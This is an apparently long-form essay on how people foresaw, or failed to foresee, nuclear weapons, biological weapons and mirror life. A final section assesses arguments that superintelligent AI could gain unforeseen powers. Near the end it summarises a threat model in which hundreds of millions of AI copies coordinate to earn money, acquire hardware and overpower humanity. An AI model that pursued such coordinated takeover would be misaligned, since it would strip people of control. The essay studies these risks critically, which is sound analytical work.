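Once physicists knew about fission, the chain reaction was easy to think of. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that only Szilard and Landau had thought of it in the previous six years, whereas Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer thought of it independently within about a week. If Rutherford had said nothing in 1933, someone would almost certainly still have thought of it in early 1939.

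Frisch at first doubted that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, because if it could, there would be no uranium deposits left in the ground. Rutherford had made a similar argument years earlier, telling a friend that if atoms could disintegrate in this way, they would have done so long ago on so old a planet. The argument holds for natural ore, but not for material that people have purified and arranged in a way that nature does not.

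### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939. Fermi had by then moved to Columbia University in New York, and Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist there, to tell Fermi that any work on a chain reaction should be kept secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and so a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

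*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Rabi asking Fermi whether chain reactions are real and Fermi answering "Nuts!" In Szilard's own account, Fermi said "Nuts!" in response to the request for secrecy, and put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent.

Aird thinks Fermi's forecast may not have been a bad one. Things with a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten, and we would need his other predictions to tell whether he was poorly calibrated or unlucky. On this view, the failure was in the wording, because most people would take "remote possibility" to mean much less than ten per cent. One commenter answered that a correct forecast does little good if its wording misleads everyone who hears it, and that the exact number hardly matters because Fermi clearly lacked most of the information he needed. Aird replied that listeners can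 ask for a number, as Rabi did.

Aird is right that one forecast cannot show whether Fermi was well calibrated. The evidence is also thin, since it is Szilard's memory, some twenty years later, of an argument in which he took the other side. But if the memory is accurate, the leading expert on neutrons gave a low probability to something that he and others confirmed within weeks. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn put uranium next to a source of slow neutrons and saw fast neutrons coming out. Fermi's own experiment, with a different design, gave the same result.

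Rabi's reply did not depend on whether the estimate was right. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

### The attempt to keep results unpublished

Szilard's main precaution was secrecy. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss chain reactions privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. After the March experiments, the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish priority, but asked the editor to delay publication. Fermi opposed the delay but accepted it after Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, outvoted him.

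Joliot-Curie's group then published its own discovery of the neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard still wanted to withhold the American papers, arguing that the French would have to do the same because the Americans would know the French results but the French would not know theirs. Fermi now thought that withholding papers made no sense. George Pegram, the head of the department, decided in favour of publishing, partly because Rabi mistakenly believed that the results had leaked. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew them, but Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

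Szilard had won over the editor of the *Physical Review*, Bohr and several leading British physicists. His plan for secrecy still failed, because any capable laboratory that preferred to publish could end it. Europe was not yet at war, openness was a strong tradition in science, and Bohr, though he had agreed to the plan, objected to secrecy on principle.

On 22 April the French group published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The publication prompted action in Germany and Britain within a week. Two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive, the German Education Ministry held a conference on uranium, and a British minister asked officials to buy all the Belgian uranium they could.

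Secrecy became common in America only in 1940. Fermi had measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which determined whether it could be used in a reactor. When Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back a paper describing how a reactor could make the element now called plutonium, a second material for bombs.

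The graphite figure may have mattered, since German physicists measured graphite badly and came to rely on heavy water from a vulnerable supply. But Ord points out that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently did not notice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a study by Katja Grace that examines whether Szilard predicted nuclear weapons and reduced the danger. His prediction is well documented, but it is much harder to show that he reduced the danger. Ord finds that the secret patent had very few strategic consequences, and Szilard also did more than anyone to interest the American government in building the weapon.

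### From tons to pounds

After April 1939 physicists mostly agreed that a chain reaction was possible, but many doubted that anyone could build a bomb. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium 238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7 per cent is uranium 235, which splits easily, and the two are chemically identical, so separating them takes an enormous amount of work. Bohr argued in April that it "would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb". Even Szilard had written in March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane and would have to go by boat.

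In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that the critical mass was 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons. His calculation was for ordinary uranium, although Ord describes the figures as being for uranium 235. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, considered nearly pure uranium 235, in which fast neutrons could sustain the reaction. A reaction that depended on slow neutrons would heat the uranium and blow it apart before much of it had split. They concluded that the critical mass was "not a matter of tons, but something like a pound or two".

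This estimate was far too low. A bare sphere of uranium 235 needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, and the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64. Frisch and Peierls were wrong by a factor of 50 or more, but they were right that an aeroplane could carry the uranium needed, which would have been impossible with 44 tons. They also foresaw how governments would come to think about the weapon. In their memorandum to the British government, they warned that no shelter would protect people on a large scale and that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of using a similar one.

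The American government was slower to act. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted in the summer of 1939, led to a committee and a promise of $6,000 for graphite and other materials. At the committee's first meeting, an army officer said that morale, not weapons, wins wars. According to Szilard, nobody in America did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. The committee's chairman later received a British report that built on Frisch and Peierls's work, and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. *Fermi and Szilard* dates the joint project to late 1941, after the physicist Mark Oliphant told his American colleagues about the British findings.

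On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium in which each fission led to about one more. Szilard recalled, in an account published by the American Institute of Physics, that he shook Fermi's hand and told him the day would go down as a black day in history.

Bohr had been partly right about how much effort building a bomb would take. Around 500,000 people worked on the American project at some point, close to 1 per cent of the country's workforce.

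### Who knew before Hiroshima

Newspaper readers knew more about atomic bombs in 1939 than in 1944. In the spring of 1939, the *New York Times* reported that a small amount of uranium 235 could destroy New York, and physicists argued in front of reporters about how large a hole the explosion would make. In June a German physicist published a calculation that enough uranium in one place would explode with exceptional violence. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrote that it would be difficult to exaggerate the power of such a weapon, and that America must build it before Germany did.

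American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, and the subject largely disappeared from public view. The possibility of a bomb was publicly known, but people outside the Manhattan Project could not tell whether it was five years away or fifty. Most of the project's workers did not know what they were making. Harry Truman, who would decide to use the bomb, learned of it only when he became president in April 1945.

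Yudkowsky uses the surprise at Hiroshima to support his "fire alarm" argument, that advanced AI may arrive without any warning that everyone accepts. Aird accepts that very few people knew about the bomb beforehand, but says that more knew than the usual story implies, since Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes. He adds that the bomb, unlike most technology, was a secret wartime military project. He also knows of no good evidence about how far off ordinary scientists and citizens thought atomic weapons were.

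The secrecy was least effective against the Soviet government, which most wanted the information. In 1940, Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American scientists had disappeared from the journals and inferred that those scientists were working on a bomb. Spies later supplied thousands of pages of detail. Ord argues that one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could work, because governments were reluctant to pay for a programme that might fail. The explosion at Hiroshima revealed to everyone that it could.

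### What the builders misjudged

The people who designed nuclear weapons knew far more about them than anyone else, but they still misjudged some of the effects. Castle Bravo, the 1954 test that exploded with 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, is the clearest example. (Ord gives the expected figure as 5.)

The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, a still heavier form, which fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. More than half of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium and frees another neutron, so the bomb had much more fuel than the designers had counted on.

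Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the Americans' declared danger zone. One of the crew died within months. Nielsen reports that more than a thousand people received serious doses of radiation. The mistake also showed American designers a cheaper way to make large bombs, and they then adopted lithium 7 as a standard ingredient.

In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on earth. He wondered whether it could make nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea undergo fusion, and whether the reaction would then spread around the world. It could spread only if the burning gas produced energy faster than it lost it. Further calculations, which turned out to be correct, convinced Teller and his colleagues that it would not, and that the danger had appeared only because his assumptions favoured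 it. The 1946 study mentioned earlier reexamined the question and reached the same conclusion.

Ord is not satisfied that the scientists handled this risk properly. They worked in secret, nobody outside could review their work, and they badly wanted the bomb. He argues that with so much at stake, the chance of a serious error should have been below 1 per cent. Yet members of the same community made a serious error over Castle Bravo, after longer study and with better knowledge of fusion.

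The comparison is less damaging because the two calculations had different aims. The Bravo team was trying to predict the yield as accurately as possible, so any reaction they overlooked would change the answer. The team studying the atmosphere only had to show that fusion could not spread, so they could deliberately overestimate the energy it would release, which left room for some mistakes. That margin would not have protected them from a reaction nobody had considered, like the lithium 7 reaction in Bravo. Ord suggests that a separate team should have checked the work independently and another should have argued the case for stopping, which would have required very little.

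Nuclear winter was a different kind of oversight, because for decades hardly anyone asked what the smoke from a nuclear war would do. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who were studying how nuclear war would affect the air, realised that smoke from the fires might block much of the sunlight. The next year a group including the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated the effect on the climate. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The ground below would cool, and crops would fail far from any explosion.

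Much of this reasoning was possible in the 1950s. Military planners knew that bombs could set whole cities on fire, and Benjamin Franklin had suggested in 1784 that a volcanic haze might have caused an unusually cold winter. But the people who understood bombs seldom studied climate, and good computer models of the atmosphere did not exist. In 1945 there were too few bombs for the question to matter. By 1983 the nuclear powers had more than 50,000 warheads and had planned how to use them without considering what may be their deadliest effect. Its severity remains uncertain because it depends on how much of a modern city would burn and how high the soot would rise.

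## Biological weapons

Biological weapons use living organisms, or the poisons they produce, to harm people, animals or crops. The science behind them came from doctors trying to cure infections, unlike the science behind nuclear weapons, which came from physicists trying to understand the atom.

### Germ theory as dual-use knowledge

Armies tried to spread disease long before anyone knew what caused it. In 1763 British officers at Fort Pitt in Pennsylvania tried to infect Native American envoys with smallpox. They knew the disease passed from the sick to the healthy, but they could not identify its cause or tell whether their attempt had worked. Historians cannot tell either, because smallpox was already in the region.

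Between the 1860s and the 1880s, Louis Pasteur in France and Robert Koch in Germany established germ theory, the finding that particular microbes cause particular diseases. It led to vaccines, clean water supplies and sterile surgery, and saved a great many lives. It also made deliberate infection a practical idea, where before it had been a superstition or a gamble. Koch's standard of proof required a researcher to isolate a microbe and then cause the disease with it in a healthy animal, so the experiment that identified the cause of a disease also showed that a person could pass it on at will.

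In 1887 Pasteur proposed killing Australia's rabbits with a bacterial disease, but the Australian authorities turned him down. Novelists imagined using germs against people. In H. G. Wells's story *The Stolen Bacillus* (1894), an anarchist steals what he believes is live cholera, meaning to put it in London's water. In Jack London's *The Unparalleled Invasion* (1910), Western governments destroy the population of China with germs dropped from aircraft. People therefore thought of biological weapons within a few years of the science making them possible.

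During the First World War, German agents secretly infected horses and mules meant for the Allied armies. The effect on the war was probably negligible.

### A ban that covered only use

In June 1925 governments met in Geneva to ban poison gas, which had killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Polish delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, asked them to include germs, and the Geneva Protocol extended the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare". Diplomats had described a weapon in a treaty before anyone could use it effectively, as they had with bombs from aircraft in 1899.

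They did so against prevailing expert opinion. Bacteriologists consulted by the League of Nations in 1924 thought that ordinary public health measures would limit the damage from a biological attack. In 1933 Leon Fox, a doctor in the American army, wrote that "practically insurmountable technical difficulties" stood in the way of biological weapons, and dismissed the subject as a newspaper scare. He also thought an epidemic would threaten the attacker's own troops.

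The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war, but governments could still develop and store them. Many countries also reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Japan and the United States both signed the protocol, but Japan did not ratify it until 1970 and the United States did not until 1975.

According to several histories, the Japanese army doctor Shiro Ishii argued that diplomats would not have bothered to outlaw biological weapons if they were useless. In the 1930s he built up a large research organisation in occupied Manchuria, later known as Unit 731, whose staff killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Japanese forces also spread disease in Chinese cities and villages. Estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, and they are unreliable because the war was causing epidemics anyway. Fox's warning about the attacker's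 troops proved correct in 1942, when one campaign infected thousands of Japanese soldiers. After the war, American officials gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in return for their data.

Britain began its own programme in 1940 and the United States followed in 1942, mainly because they feared Germany was ahead. Investigators later found that Germany had done very little, since Hitler had forbidden offensive work. British tests left Gruinard, a Scottish island, closed to the public until 1990. In 1944 Britain ordered half a million anthrax bombs from America, but the war ended before the factory could make them.

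The law had a poor record in these years. It did not stop Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, from using biological weapons, and Britain prepared to retaliate with them even though it had ratified. The law may have made leaders more reluctant to strike first, but they also feared retaliation and doubted that the weapons would work, and it is hard to separate these motives.

### The 1972 convention and the Sverdlovsk leak

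President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other advisers had pointed out that America already had nuclear weapons and gained little from germs. Poorer countries could copy a germ weapon much more easily than an atomic bomb, so developing germ weapons would show them how to threaten the United States. This was a better argument for restraint than any the diplomats of 1925 had, because it appealed to the interests of the strongest country.

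The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, and it covered their development, production, acquisition and storage. The same organisms and equipment are used in medicine, so whether the convention allows them depends on their purpose. A laboratory may hold a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. This makes violations hard to prove even with on-site inspections, which the convention did not provide for.

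The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme. From about 1973 it ran much of the work through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that made civilian medicines as a cover. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons was a trick.

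In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, puts the toll at 68 deaths within six weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city and interviewed the victims' families. The team mapped where the victims had been on one particular day and found that most had been in a narrow band running downwind from the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin had by then admitted that the military was responsible.

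The question took 13 years and a change of regime to settle. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. People had imagined such a programme, but this one was hidden, and the treaty may have helped to hide it by encouraging other countries to believe the problem was solved. Governments then spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

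Intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated biological weapons programs. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War of 1991, but United Nations inspectors did not establish this until 1995. In 2003 the American government justified invading Iraq partly by describing mobile germ laboratories that did not exist.

### Asilomar

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane partly anticipated genetic engineering, the one item on Ord's list for 1930 that nobody seemed to have conceived of. In *Daedalus* (1924) he imagined that scientists would invent a new alga, which would fix nitrogen from the air, escape and fill the oceans. He had no idea how anyone would make it, because nobody yet knew what genes were made of.

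By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease, and in July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments. Researchers around the world largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules in June 1976.

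The scientists had acted on a danger before it harmed anyone, which no builder of aircraft or ammonia plants had done. The meeting was less orderly than its reputation suggests. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human" and says the participants began to settle on guidelines only after lawyers raised liability.

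The feared accidents did not happen. Precautions may have helped, but the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years and no disaster followed, so the danger was probably small. The moratorium lasted less than a year, so it did little harm compared with such an accident.

Critics object that the Asilomar conference dealt with accidents and set weapons aside. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, had already told disarmament negotiators in Geneva in 1970 that molecular biology could produce new weapons. One of the working groups that prepared the meeting wrote that military use might be the greatest hazard, but the organisers kept the subject off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended while their government was preparing to apply the same techniques to weapons in secret.

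The organisers had some reason to leave out weapons. They wanted agreement on questions that biologists could answer, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after they met. Discussing weapons at a meeting in California would hardly have changed Soviet policy. But the omission left biologists in the habit of asking whether an experiment could escape, and seldom what somebody else might do with the result. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control wild mice published a mousepox study whose result suggested a potential for harm that they had not expected.

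### Attacks that failed or never came

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried repeatedly between 1990 and 1995 to carry out biological attacks. It had hundreds of millions of dollars, trained scientists and its own laboratories, and the police left it largely alone. As far as anyone knows, the biological attacks killed nobody, and most people in Tokyo did not realise they had taken place. The cult killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 with nerve gas, a chemical weapon.

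Many people took the subway attack as a sign that worse was coming. In December 2008 an American commission led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred by that date, and none has occurred since. The worst biological attack in the United States, in which letters containing anthrax were mailed in 2001, killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before he could stand trial.

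These cases suggest that the practical difficulty of biological weapons has protected people more than the law has. Aum failed even though it knew that microbes cause disease and had a laboratory and a budget. The forecasters seem to have reasoned from what an attacker could do in principle, much as British planners did about bombers, and given too little weight to failed attempts.

The reassurance has limits. The Soviet programme showed that a state with enough specialists could overcome difficulties that a cult could not. Half a century of few deaths is also weak evidence about the risk of an event that might happen once in several centuries and kill millions. And the barrier depends on expertise being scarce, which better tools could change. That possibility underlies both the forecasts of AI skill in virology and Nielsen's fear of cheap "recipes for ruin".

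### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned about mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses just one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms.

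Living things recognise one another largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of those molecules, so much of an immune system might fail to notice it, and the microbes and viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without natural limits. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence of their safety.

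The idea of mirror life goes back at least to Pasteur, who discovered the handedness of biological molecules and wondered what would happen if they could be replaced with their mirror images. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) dates the first warning to 1992, when scientists pointed out in *Science* that mirror organisms would resist attack from normal life. Few people took notice, because making such an organism seemed a remote prospect.

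In February 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. Ornes reports that everybody there found the idea exciting. They hoped the bacteria could make mirror molecules, which might be good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala, who was later the first author of the warning.

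John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, told Ornes that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there. Chemists did not know how far biologists had got in building cells, and biologists did not know which large mirror molecules chemists could make. Nuclear winter had gone unnoticed for a similar reason.

The second warning came from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose job was to look for dangers. He began studying whether mirror cells were safe with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the immunologists and ecologists he asked. By early 2024 a larger group was trying systematically to refute the claim that mirror cells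 would threaten humanity, but its members ended up writing a 299-page technical report supporting it.

The group's failure to refute its own fear is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it has some value because several members had to turn against work they had planned or spent years on. Timothy Hand, an immunologist in Pittsburgh who did not take part in the 2019 meeting, at first saw no problem, since the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps by which the body detects an infection.

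### Disagreement about the danger

Estimates of when anyone could make mirror life vary widely. Adamala's group put it 10 to 30 years away, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, puts it at least a decade away. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says it is far beyond present science. In *Mirror life at the crossroads*, Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues (2026) describe a meeting in Tokyo in September 2025 at which a leading researcher on synthetic cells suggested that even a hundred years might not be enough.

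Specialists also disagree about whether a mirror organism would thrive if it escaped. Chikara Furusawa, who studies microbial evolution, told a second Japanese meeting that mirror bacteria would have few enemies but little they could eat. He expected them to adapt slowly because they could not exchange genes with natural bacteria, and he thought the global threat was relatively low. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, ranked mirror life at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that the immune system can respond to some mirror-image molecules found in natural microbes, though they doubt that this response would be enough.

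In the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a record of an American workshop, one participant says that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. Nobody can observe how a mirror bacterium behaves without making one, which people have been warned not to do. Researchers can more easily reduce some of the uncertainty by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has drawn up a list of low-risk experiments of this kind.

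The case for banning mirror life does not require the danger to be likely. If creating it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be about 8 million. A participant at the Tokyo meeting objected that anything looks dangerous if one lists only its hazards, and this kind of reasoning could block almost any research. It is more persuasive for mirror organisms because their benefits are small. Imperiale and Casadevall support research on mirror molecules but oppose making organisms, partly because chemists may find safer ways to produce the same drugs. Someone at the Tokyo meeting similarly said that many of the benefits would not require a living organism.

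Most people at that meeting nevertheless saw nothing wrong with creating mirror cells that were fragile and contained. Yoshihiro Shimizu, whose work in Japan underlies much synthetic cell research, argued that restricting a field prevents discoveries nobody can predict. That is true, but some of those discoveries would be harmful.

### What governments and scientists have done

The warning has changed behaviour faster than the 1992 warning did. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, held fifty years after the first Asilomar conference, nearly 100 people, according to Think Global Health, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for work to make mirror organisms. The scientists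 behind the warning know of nobody still trying to make them.

All of this is voluntary. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life, which he considers a simple request. Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is much harder. Adamala would stop before anyone builds a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, while Zhu wants to build it because it could produce medicines. In Tokyo, most researchers resisted any limit that might rule out their own work.

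Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, doubt that governments can wait and adapt, because there are few reliable early signs and it might be too late to contain mirror life once the first experiment succeeds. They recommend that the United States commit itself never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. The history of biological weapons supports this recommendation. Britain and America started their programmes because they feared a German programme that barely existed, and Soviet officials did not trust that America had renounced its biological weapons, although it had. Kalra and colleagues also worry that some government might mistake mirror life for a weapon it could control, as Ishii did with disease. A public warning could encourage that mistake, but the relevant science is already published,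 so secrecy would probably not prevent it.

Work on defences has only begun. In November 2026, Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that researchers at Strathclyde and Durham universities had proposed a test for mirror organisms. The test would detect them by the direction in which light from a stained sample twists. The researchers have not yet run it, and plan to start with ordinary cells.

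## Artificial intelligence: the argument from past surprises and the record since 2025

People made every discovery described so far, even when they did not understand what they had found. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work otherwise requiring human thought, could make some of the next ones. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text. The newest can write and run programs and work on a task for many hours without supervision.

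Some writers cite past surprises to argue that machines more capable than people would acquire powers we cannot anticipate. This claim is hard to test in advance. Forecasts about particular skills are easier to check, and since 2025 it has become possible to check several, mainly in virology and hacking.

### Chimpanzees and conquistadors

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, but the human brain is about three times as large, and humans do things no chimpanzee could imagine, such as making rifles and passing laws that protect chimpanzees from being shot. The argument is that if machines one day exceed us as far as we exceed chimpanzees, they will do things we cannot imagine either. Some versions place every mind on a single scale, with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100, and expect AI to end up hundreds of points above Einstein.

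The history of weapons does not support so strong a conclusion. Someone had imagined aircraft, atomic bombs and germ warfare well before anyone made them work, whereas chimpanzees have no conception of human powers.

In 2026 the economist James Miller drew on human history instead, in an essay he wrote with extensive help from an AI system. He lists thirteen ways superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could go wrong, and gives precedents for each. Several of these precedents are conquests. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire with a small expedition, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men. Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, used slightly better ships and guns to force trading terms on much larger states. Miller infers that a modest lead in planning, coordination and ruthlessness can be enough to take over a society.

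One weakness of the chimpanzee argument is that machines might never surpass us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees. The conquests help answer this objection, because the Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs and still won. But because both sides were human, the conquests are poor evidence for powers beyond anyone's understanding. The Aztecs had never seen a horse or a gun, yet they learned to fight both within months. In the summer of 1520 they drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men.

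Cortés returned the next year with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. In between, smallpox had killed a large part of Tenochtitlan's population, including the new emperor. Miller credits Cortés with winning over discontented peoples, but his account of Mexico leaves out the smallpox.

Cortés's allies do little to weaken Miller's case, since finding allies was part of the skill Miller describes, and an AI system might find human ones. The smallpox epidemic weakens it more, because Cortés neither planned nor understood it. Selection bias is also a problem, because lists of precedents rarely include failed expeditions. In 1528 another Spanish commander, Pánfilo de Narváez, marched into Florida with about 300 men and weapons much like those of Cortés, and only four of the men survived.

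### Brains or culture

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that people who draw the comparison with chimpanzees credit the individual brain with something many brains did together. He identifies two great differences between chimpanzees and modern humans: we have a language that can express abstract ideas, and we build on our ancestors' inventions. He thinks each of these steps from nothing to something can happen only once, so a machine could improve on our physics but could not repeat the step from having none to having some.

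The timing supports him. Early humans had roughly our brains and presumably could have learned mathematics, but had nobody to teach them. Most of the growth in human power came later, through the cumulative culture that began with stone tools.

The writer David Chapman makes the same objection more bluntly. He says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and really powerful technology began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He adds that the industrial revolution almost certainly owed nothing to a rise in innate intelligence. He is surely right about the industrial revolution, but his first claim goes too far. Unlike chimpanzees, human hunters with spears and fire had spread over most of the world long before anyone farmed, and had probably helped to wipe out many of its largest animals.

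Vinding also disputes the single scale of intelligence, on which the distance from a dull person to a genius is tiny. He cites chess, where Elo ratings measure players' relative strength. A beginner is rated about 300, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Estimates put a perfect machine at around 3600. The human range is more than three times as wide as the gap between the best human and perfection. Computers also took four decades to cross most of that range, from beating novices in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997, while computing power grew about a millionfold.

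Vinding acknowledges that chess is only one limited game. A further difficulty is that a small gap near the top can still decide who wins. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game. For Carlsen against the perfect machine, D is about 718, so his expected score is 1.6 per cent.

Finally, he argues that future machines would not baffle us the way we baffle chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish don't understand us because they cannot grasp abstractions at all, whereas people already know a lot about minds in general. We can also use physics to calculate the most computing that even a machine the size of the solar system could do.

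This is reassuring about people's ability to understand a new capability once somebody shows it to them, but much less so about their ability to foresee it. Vinding cites our ability to predict the motion of the planets as one example of how much we know. The scientist of 1890 in Clarke's story could predict it too, and would still have ruled out an explosion from two pieces of uranium.

### What survives of the argument

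Culture explains most of the growth in human power, but it can accumulate only in minds able to absorb it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have never learned to talk. Brains and culture were both necessary, so the replies from Vinding and Chapman weaken the argument but do not refute it.

They are also less comforting about AI than about a clever animal, because a language model starts with a culture. Its training gives it much of what people have written down, and a company can copy whatever one version learns. Vinding mainly argues against the idea that a single machine will suddenly leap ahead of everyone, and he says explicitly that his essay is not a case for complacency.

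Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Suppose a company trains a system that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Training takes far more computing than running the system, so the hardware used for training could then run many copies. The essay estimates how many by dividing the computing needed for training by the computing needed to run one copy for a year. Using a published estimate of both amounts, and assuming that such a system arrives around 2036, it calculates that the hardware could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If those copies coordinated against people, they could earn money, buy more hardware and grow in number.

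The essay deliberately leaves aside whether AI systems would want to do this, and its figure could be wrong by a large factor. But even if no AI system turned against anyone, hundreds of millions of capable researchers would find latent capabilities sooner than today's scientists can, and other people would have less time to prepare for each one. The chimpanzee argument seems most useful as a reason to expect surprises to come faster. It gives only weak grounds for expecting powers that we could never comprehend.

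### A virology threshold passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict important events. For its July 2025 report, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both laboratory biology and biosecurity.

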